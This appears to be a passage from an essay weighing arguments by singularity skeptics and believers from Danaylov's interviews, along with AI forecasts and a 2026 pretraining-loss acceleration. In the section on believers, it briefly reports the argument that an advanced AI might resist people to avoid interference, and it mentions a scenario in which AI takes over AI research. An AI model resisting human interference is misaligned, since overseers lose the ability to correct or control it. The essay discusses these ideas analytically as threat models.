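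Mitchell can answer that she expected machines to do well in subjects like mathematics. Washington Legal Foundation's *Doubting the AI Mystics* (2019) summarizes her view as that AI excels only where there are "clear rules" and straightforward rewards. Its example is AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in a few hours and then played a hundred games against one of the best conventional programs, winning 28 and losing none. Writing a proof in Lean is similar, because the checker accepts or rejects each attempt and a model can practise without human help. But a chess program chooses among a few dozen legal moves, whereas someone trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis has to invent useful concepts, which is hard to describe as anything but abstraction.

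Mitchell has continued to test abstraction directly. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), she and her colleagues gave models puzzles made of coloured grids, each built around a simple concept such as "inside" or "on top of". The models had to give both the answer and the rule they had used. When the grids came as text, the best models answered about as accurately as people, but their rules more often relied on accidental features of the examples, much as the student's network had relied on blurry backgrounds. When the grids came as pictures, accuracy dropped sharply. However, the study tested models from 2025, and the largest gains in mathematics came later.

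Marcus has changed his mind less than the results might suggest. According to the description of his conversation with the physicist Brian Greene, World Science Festival's *The Uncomfortable Truth About AI "Reasoning"*, the field is "quietly" abandoning the hypothesis that scale is enough. He has a point, because since 2024 the leading companies have also trained their models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, let them work for longer before answering, and connected them to other programs. Lean is a rule-based system, so a language model that writes proofs for it is a hybrid of roughly the kind he recommended. But Lean only rejects mistakes. The ideas come from a network that learned from data, without the built-in knowledge of space, time and causes that he and Davis thought necessary.

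The claim that "present methods" will not be enough is also hard to refute, because the methods keep changing. Nobody can now show that the networks of 2012 or 2019 would have led to AGI, and they probably would not have. But if every addition to them counts as proof that Marcus was right, his claim no longer helps much in predicting when AGI will arrive. He also predicted, more usefully, that progress would stall until researchers found something fundamentally different, but so far it has not stalled.

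### Nicolelis and Cicurel on why a computer cannot be a brain

Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, is an unlikely person to call a technology impossible, since he built the brain-controlled exoskeleton that a paraplegic man used to kick off the 2014 football World Cup. Cicurel is a mathematician who helped found the Blue Brain project, a Swiss attempt to simulate a brain, according to Pacífico and Dantas (2023) in a review of the two men's book, *The Relativistic Brain* (2015). Danaylov (2015) interviewed them for ninety minutes in *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel* and got through only half his questions. Their book is about Turing machines, which are idealized computers with unlimited memory. No digital computer can calculate anything that a Turing machine cannot.

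Nicolelis told Kathleen Miles in a 2015 interview for The WorldPost that the brain "is not a mechanism; it's an organism". He argues that evolution is a long series of accidents that would never happen the same way twice, and that nobody can reverse-engineer something nobody engineered. But a thing can be copied even if its history can't be repeated, just as a surveyor can map a valley to the nearest centimetre although no one could make a river carve it again.

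The next premise is that there are two kinds of information. Shannon information, named after the mathematician Claude Shannon, is the kind engineers measure in bits. It ignores meaning, so a poem and a string of nonsense can contain the same amount. Social Democracy for the 21st Century's *Miguel Nicolelis and Ronald Cicurel on the Human Mind* (2016), a reader's summary of the book, explains that they contrast this with "Gödelian" information, which carries meaning and which Turing machines cannot handle. It exists only in the tissue that holds it, so nobody can extract it and run it on something else. The name refers to Kurt Gödel, who proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Nicolelis takes this to show that mathematicians need intuition, which he says a computer will never produce. Kirkpatrick (2025) similarly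 argues that mathematicians prove theorems that lie outside computers' logic. The usual reply is that a person can be sure that Gödel's unprovable statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and people have no infallible way of knowing that either.

Nicolelis and Cicurel propose that the brain's electromagnetic fields could hold this other kind of information. On their account, a neuron's spikes are roughly digital, since it either fires or does not. But the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions also act as "biological coils", and their combined fields vary continuously, affect the neurons and bind the whole brain together. They argue that this analogue part is not computable, meaning that no program could work out what it will do. If they are right, no Turing machine can simulate a brain, and Kurzweil's plan fails.

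The step from "analogue" to "not computable" is the weakest. Nicolelis told Miles that people misuse the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can do any calculation a person could do by following fixed rules. He is right that the thesis concerns calculation and proves nothing about nature. Nature may therefore contain something a computer cannot simulate, but electromagnetic fields are a poor candidate. Physicists have known the equations for them since the 1860s, and engineers solve those equations on computers to design antennas. *Toward a formal theory for computing machines* states more generally that a Turing machine can simulate "every physical system whose defining equations are known". A computer rounds off continuous quantities, but the brain is warm and noisy, and rounding errors smaller than this noise should make no difference to how it works.

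Nicolelis also compares the brain to the weather and the stock market, which nobody can predict exactly. Weather is unpredictable because small errors grow until they make the forecast useless, yet meteorologists simulate realistic storms every day. Likewise, a simulated brain would have to behave as the original might have, but it would not have to predict what that person will search for on Google tomorrow, the example Nicolelis gave Miles.

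The book does offer 23 predictions that others could use to refute the theory. One is that the coils stop working in deep sleep and under anaesthesia, and another is that more complex brains have more of the connecting fibres. Confirming these predictions could support the idea that fields matter to consciousness, but it wouldn't show whether the fields are computable, because a theory with computable fields could make the same predictions. If fields do matter, engineers might use them too. *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, a 2025 paper on a similar theory, presents them as a route to conscious AI.

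Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist who appeared on the show in September 2013, and the physicist Roger Penrose think that consciousness arises from quantum vibrations in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons. Hameroff calls the assumption that a neuron is a simple on-off switch "a tremendous insult to neurons" (Danaylov, 2013, *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*). Critics reply that a warm brain would destroy these quantum states almost at once. Hameroff cites evidence of quantum effects in photosynthesis and of vibrations in microtubules at ordinary temperatures. Even if he is right about the vibrations, ordinary computers can simulate quantum mechanics, though very slowly. Penrose therefore has to add a non-computable process, which no accepted physical theory contains, to argue that computers cannot reproduce the mind. The theory is also about consciousness, which a machine might not need in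 order to design its own successor.

### Brain simulation in practice

Danaylov had already heard the case for brain simulation in December 2011 from the neuroscientist Randal Koene. In *Randal Koene*, Danaylov (2011) describes Koene's goal as "whole brain emulation", copying the circuits of one particular brain. *SIM video podcast interview with Dr Randal A Koene* summarizes Koene's answers. He called the brain a biological machine whose mechanisms people can rebuild in another device, and said there was "no magical ingredient" to wait for. He expected the work to take much less than hundreds of years, depending on the effort put into it.

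Minsky was among those who say that science understands too little about the brain. Danaylov's *Marvin Minsky and The Beginning of AI* (2016) links to an older interview in which Minsky told Kurzweil that nobody can understand a computer by knowing how its transistors work. He thought researchers needed a theory of thinking first, or they would not know what to look for in the brain. Koene replied to this sort of objection that copying a brain does not require understanding it fully. Somebody who copied a computer transistor by transistor would get a machine that runs the same programs, whether or not they could read them. The difficulty is measuring every part accurately enough, and Koene wanted to work piece by piece, checking each copied piece against recordings from the living brain.

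That difficulty remains enormous. The Human Brain Project, for which Henry Markram had won a billion euros, ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* shows Markram still pursuing AGI based on the brain. According to The Transmitter's *Artificial intelligence*, researchers published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain in spring 2025, after seven years of work. A human brain is more than a million times larger than that sample. To map one in seven years, researchers would have to work a million times faster, which Kurzweil would count as about twenty doublings.

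Simulations of small brains are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues used a fruit fly's wiring diagram to simulate its brain with more than 125,000 simplified neurons. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and most of the team's predictions about feeding held up in experiments on real flies. This counts somewhat against Chomsky's suspicion that wiring is the wrong place to look, but it covers only a few simple behaviours.

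None of the recent results in mathematics came from this work. The artificial neurons in a language model descend from a simplified mathematical model of nerve cells that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, and they have not become much more like real nerve cells since. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) makes the point in its title. Claude could therefore help to prove the Riemann hypothesis whether or not a computer can simulate a brain, and its success is no evidence either way. Danaylov notes that in 2012 Marcus, too, expected neuroscience to be the way forward, but that "the breakthroughs came from somewhere else entirely".

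Nicolelis and Cicurel assumed a closer connection, as if a machine had to copy the brain to do the brain's work. The abstract of their book on the Nicolelis Lab website describes it as "discrediting pseudo-scientific predictions" that machines will soon replace humans. Nicolelis reasoned the same way when he told Miles that computer-written text would contain no metaphors, second meanings or irony, all of which language models now produce on request.

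## Whether the singularity is a forecast or a faith

Several of Danaylov's guests doubted that the singularity would happen, partly because of who believes in it and why. Its proponents promise immortality and abundance within a lifetime, and religions made similar promises long before computers existed. Guests who made this comparison usually also gave evidence-based arguments, and only those could show that the forecast is wrong.

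### Horgan and Lanier

Danaylov interviewed the science journalist John Horgan in October 2010, shortly after the futurist Jason Silva had passionately defended the singularity. In *John Horgan On The End Of Science*, Danaylov (2010) calls Horgan perhaps the best-known critic of both Kurzweil and the singularity. Horgan took up science writing because he thought the search for pure knowledge was the noblest thing people do, but years of interviewing famous scientists convinced him that the greatest discoveries had already been made. That became the thesis of his book *The End of Science* (1996). In *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, a summary from the following year, he describes science as "a bounded enterprise" with social, economic and physical limits.

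He applied this doubt to the singularity in a 2008 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He argued that neuroscientists have not worked out the neural code, the rules by which the firing of neurons becomes a perception or a memory, so nobody is close to copying a mind. This is an argument from evidence, and it counts against Kurzweil's plan to learn from the brain. It is much weaker against language models, which draw little on neuroscience. The wider thesis doesn't rule out Good's intelligence explosion either, because a machine could improve its successor through better engineering, without a discovery as deep as evolution. Horgan has become less sure of the thesis, according to DS Pod's *Losing Sight of the End of Science*.

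In the same article, Horgan called the singularity a religious vision, not a scientific one. Lanier centred his case on that comparison. A passage from his book *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), included in *Jaron Lanier on Staying Human*, calls the singularity "an apocalyptic idea". Danaylov, who spoke with Lanier in May 2011, says in *Jaron Lanier* (Socrates, 2011) that he "certainly" disagrees with the claim about religion. He found Lanier's reasoning less sound in conversation than in the book, but adds that his own poor questions may have been to blame.

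Lanier's better arguments concern software and measurement. Like Mitchell, he says that programs improve far more slowly than the chips they run on, partly because new software has to fit around old software that is impractical to replace. Lanier also warns in the book that people lower their own standards to make a computer seem clever, so a machine may pass a Turing test because the judge was generous. This is a good objection to using the test as a milestone, but it does not apply to a proof in Lean, which a program checks mechanically.

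Lanier also makes an economic argument. Translation programs depend on the work of human translators, who often receive nothing for it. In *The Myth Of AI*, he compares this to telling labourers that they are building a pyramid for a god when they are really serving an elite. He may be right about who profits, but that could be true whether AI advances quickly or slowly.

The remark about religion cannot refute the forecast, because people can believe something true for bad reasons. Johannes Kepler believed that God had designed the heavens according to geometry. This belief led him to a false theory, in which the planets' orbits fit around five nested solids, and also to three laws of planetary motion that astronomers still use. Astronomers needed observations to tell which was right, since Kepler's faith had inspired both. A motive can be a reason to check a claim more carefully, especially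 if the person making it is selling something. But skeptics have motives too, such as professional pride or a dislike of the people they criticize.

People who call the singularity a faith may also mean that no evidence could count against it. That is true of some versions, but those with a date can be proved wrong. Kurzweil's prediction will fail if no machine passes the Turing test by 2029, and the thirty-year period in Vinge's prediction ended in 2023.

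### Shermer and Becker

Danaylov met Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, at the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2011. Danaylov (2012) explains in *Michael Shermer* that he invited Shermer for balance, as someone who "calls himself a skeptic and not a singularitarian". They discussed the singularity and religion, life extension, mind uploading, and how to be both a skeptic and an optimist.

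Shermer described one of his doubts in *In the Year 9595*, his Scientific American column about the summit. He had asked Ferrucci whether Watson knew it had won *Jeopardy!*, and Ferrucci replied that it did, "because I told it that it won". Shermer argues that storing a fact is very different from feeling triumphant. This is a reasonable argument about consciousness but, like Hameroff's theory, it does not bear on an intelligence explosion.

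His remark about believers in Lifeboat Foundation's *Why Pessimistic Predictions For Future of AI May be More Hype than High Tech* is more general. He says that educated people can be better than others at finding evidence for beliefs they hold for other reasons. This must apply to clever skeptics too, and his episode is titled "Be Skeptical! (Even of Skeptics)".

Danaylov interviewed Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, in July 2025. Becker's book *More Everything Forever* attacks Silicon Valley's plans for godlike AI, digital immortality and space empires. By then, the believers he had in mind included some of the richest people in the world. Danaylov sided with him. Socrates (2025), in *Adam Becker on More Everything Forever and Big Tech’s Future Myths*, calls the book a "long-overdue reality check" and lists among his favourite quotations Becker's remark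 that Silicon Valley has "confused science fiction with science".

Becker told the podcast StarTalk that his method was to collect the predictions and check them with experts in each field. Elon Musk, for example, wants a million people on Mars by 2050, but settlers would face dangerous radiation and soil full of toxic salts called perchlorates. Anyone can check these objections, which don't depend on Musk's wealth or motives. They don't apply to AI, so Becker needs a separate argument there. His chapter on Kurzweil, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), criticizes the "law of accelerating returns", the exponential trend that Kurzweil believes makes the singularity certain. Becker has a point about certainty, since a past trend continues only as long as its causes do, but this doesn't establish how likely the singularity is.

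He also told Danaylov that people are solving imaginary future problems "while the world burns right in front of us". But calling the problems imaginary assumes that the forecast is wrong, so it cannot be a reason to reject the forecast.

### Believers who disagreed

Two days before the Shermer episode, Danaylov posted an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, a research group worried about advanced AI. They discussed the charge that belief in the singularity is religious, which Muehlhauser knew from both sides as a pastor's son who had left Christianity for atheism. In Danaylov's favourite quotation from the interview, Muehlhauser says that superhuman AI will arrive this century and "by default, it will be disastrous for humanity" (Danaylov, 2012, *Luke Muehlhauser*). He wanted researchers to help by solving problems in mathematics, decision theory and cognitive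 science.

Muehlhauser set out his reasons the same year in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, written with Anna Salamon. They give no exact date and admit that experts have a poor record of predicting AI. They argue that a machine as capable as a person would soon have advantages that no person has. Its owners could run it faster, give it more hardware and make thousands of copies, each with everything the original had learned. Some of the copies could then work on improving the design. The danger is that a machine might resist people, even without hating them, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interference. This argument does not rely on Kurzweil's curves or on a theory of the brain. Its weakest point is how quickly the copies could improve the design, a question Good left open.

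Frank Tipler, a physicist at Tulane University, was far more certain. His episode, "The Laws of Physics Say The Singularity is Inevitable!", came out in October 2013, just over three weeks after Chomsky had called the singularity science fiction. The notes in Danaylov's *Frank J. Tipler* (2013) describe Tipler's path from Christian fundamentalism through atheism and back to Christianity. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Frank J. Tipler*, Tipler told Danaylov that he could not see why the singularity was inevitable because he did not understand the laws of physics.

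Tipler argues in his books that the universe must eventually collapse to a final point, and that it can do so without breaking the laws of quantum mechanics only if intelligent life has spread everywhere and steers the collapse. Biological creatures could not survive the heat, he says, so life must by then consist of computers. In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), Tipler adds that science contains an ethical system that will prevent AIs from destroying humanity "even if they wished to do so".

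Most cosmologists would reject the first step. Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and Tipler has to assume that future life will reverse this. Even if he were right, the deadline would be billions of years away, so it could not support his prediction in *BUT WE SHALL ALL BE CHANGED* (Tipler, 2009) that he would live to see human-level AI. He also based that prediction on estimates of computing power like Kurzweil's.

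Lanier's label therefore suits Tipler much better than Muehlhauser. Tipler openly connected the singularity with his religion and thought physics guaranteed a good outcome, while Muehlhauser expected a catastrophe unless people worked to prevent it.

### How forecasts of AI have fared

Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. These failed predictions gave skeptics good reason to discount new ones.

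Recent forecasts, by contrast, have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with eighteen months of progress. The public underestimated AI the most, along with superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but were also too cautious. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months generally took between six and eighteen. They came closest despite having the strongest financial motive to exaggerate, which weakens the case for dismissing a forecast because of who made it.

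| Prediction | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves an open problem of the order of the Millennium Prize Problems | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability | end of 2026 (most forecasters) | April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue | end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
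| AI scores 23 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test | end of 2026 (Todd) | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people the most. When the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted these advances in July 2025, Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

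Most of the more cautious forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Kurzweil defined the singularity by how deeply it transforms people's lives, and those have changed far less than one might expect from the test scores.

Todd's comparison shows that AI has improved faster than most people expected, but not why. Larger budgets, more chips and more human researchers could produce the same scores as machines that improve themselves. One of the most accurate forecasts he discusses is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of its pace, but *AI 2027* places the takeover of research in 2027, so the record so far cannot confirm that part.

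### The acceleration of 2026

More direct evidence comes from the loss of OpenAI's models during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A lower loss means better predictions. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analysed figures for thirteen models that OpenAI had tested on its own computer code. They found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times faster. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Assuming the usual natural logarithm, perplexity had been falling by about 2 percent a year and is now falling by about 14 percent.

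A jump like this might appear at the start of an intelligence explosion, but it could have other causes. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and benefited from two years of ordinary research at once. If gw is right, the rate should drop again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. METR fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, which shows one change of speed. In an explosion the line would keep getting steeper, but less than a year of data is too little to tell whether it is doing so.

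Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Measures that combine many tests did not show the same break, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs.

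The most useful distinction is Tom Davidson's, between how soon AI will fully automate AI research and whether progress would then accelerate. He draws it in *Updates from METR report* (2026), which discusses a different METR report, on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The report strongly persuaded him that automation is closer than he had thought, because AI was already speeding up research more than he had expected. He changed his mind only moderately about acceleration. Good's mechanism would work only if the improvements outpaced the growing difficulty of the research even without extra computing power.

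### How Danaylov changed his mind

Danaylov once believed in the singularity himself. In 2006 he read *The Singularity Is Near* and *Accelerando*, Charles Stross's novel about the singularity, and they made him want to dedicate his life to the subject. He told the philosopher Cadell Last in Philosophy Portal's *The Technological Singularity as Story* that he was "a total singularity fan" for several years and saw the world through that one model.

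Danaylov gives much of the credit for changing this to Karl Schroeder, a Canadian science fiction writer and futurist whom he first interviewed in the early 2010s. Schroeder called the singularity a good model but advised him to treat it like a camera lens, which brings out some things and distorts others, and to change lenses from time to time. Danaylov says this "literally blew my mind". The other guest he singled out to Last was the historian Ada Palmer, who showed him that scholars tell different stories about the Renaissance, none of them inevitable. Danaylov did not credit Chomsky, Horgan, Lanier or any other well-known skeptic with changing his mind.

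In the June 2015 podcast, Danaylov said he had become less convinced of the singularity. The episode also covered whether Kurzweil's accelerating returns are real and why the future needs diversity, a theme Danaylov later developed. That August he debated Norman Ball for two and a half hours on the question "Ray Kurzweil: Visionary or Fraud?" His post about it, *Nikola Danaylov vs Norman Ball Debate on “Ray Kurzweil: Visionary or Fraud?”* (2015), gives neither his side nor a result. The debate question is about Kurzweil's character, which doesn't settle whether his predicted dates are right.

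Danaylov's book *Conversations with the Future* (2017) presents "21 visions" from people he found worth hearing, so the selection does not show how many experts hold each view. Mind Matters (2021) reports that in one part he sympathizes with people who fear the singularity but then lists reasons not to fear it, including immortality, utopia and freedom from biological limits. Lanier had already called these promises religious.

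Meanwhile, Danaylov was developing another argument, that "technology is not enough". *Technology is Not Enough* (Danaylov, 2016) describes technology as a "magnifying mirror". He returned to this image in a later book chapter, quoted in another Mind Matters article (2021), which urges people to spend more effort on improving themselves. In a post on his site, he also argued that a "multiplicity" of futures would be safer and ethically better than a singularity. These arguments concern what people should want rather than how likely the singularity is, so someone who expected superhuman machines next year could agree with all of them.

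Danaylov later reversed his view of the religious comparison. Thirteen years after rejecting it in Lanier's case, he opened *Get Your Why before AI* (Danaylov, 2024) with the words "Technology is the new religion" and called entrepreneurs its prophets. He went further in July 2026, when he criticized Kurzweil's division of the history of the universe into six epochs, from physics and chemistry through life, brains and technology to a last one in which the universe "wakes up". *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison* (Danaylov, 2026) calls this "creationism in scientific clothing" because it treats humanity as a chosen species and promises a heaven, though Danaylov still calls Kurzweil a genius.

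Part of his objection rests on evidence. Evolution branches in many directions and has no goal, so it doesn't support the idea that history leads to a single end. This is a good argument against the six epochs, but not against Good's intelligence explosion, which doesn't depend on a cosmic purpose. The rest of his objection, that the story promises what religions promise, has the same weakness as when Lanier made it.

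Danaylov now says that the future is a story people can choose to write. He grew up in communist Bulgaria, and he argues from experience that East and West built very different societies with much the same technology. The example supports his claim that politics decides how people live with their machines. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the predicted machines will be built, since both sides built computers, rockets and nuclear weapons.
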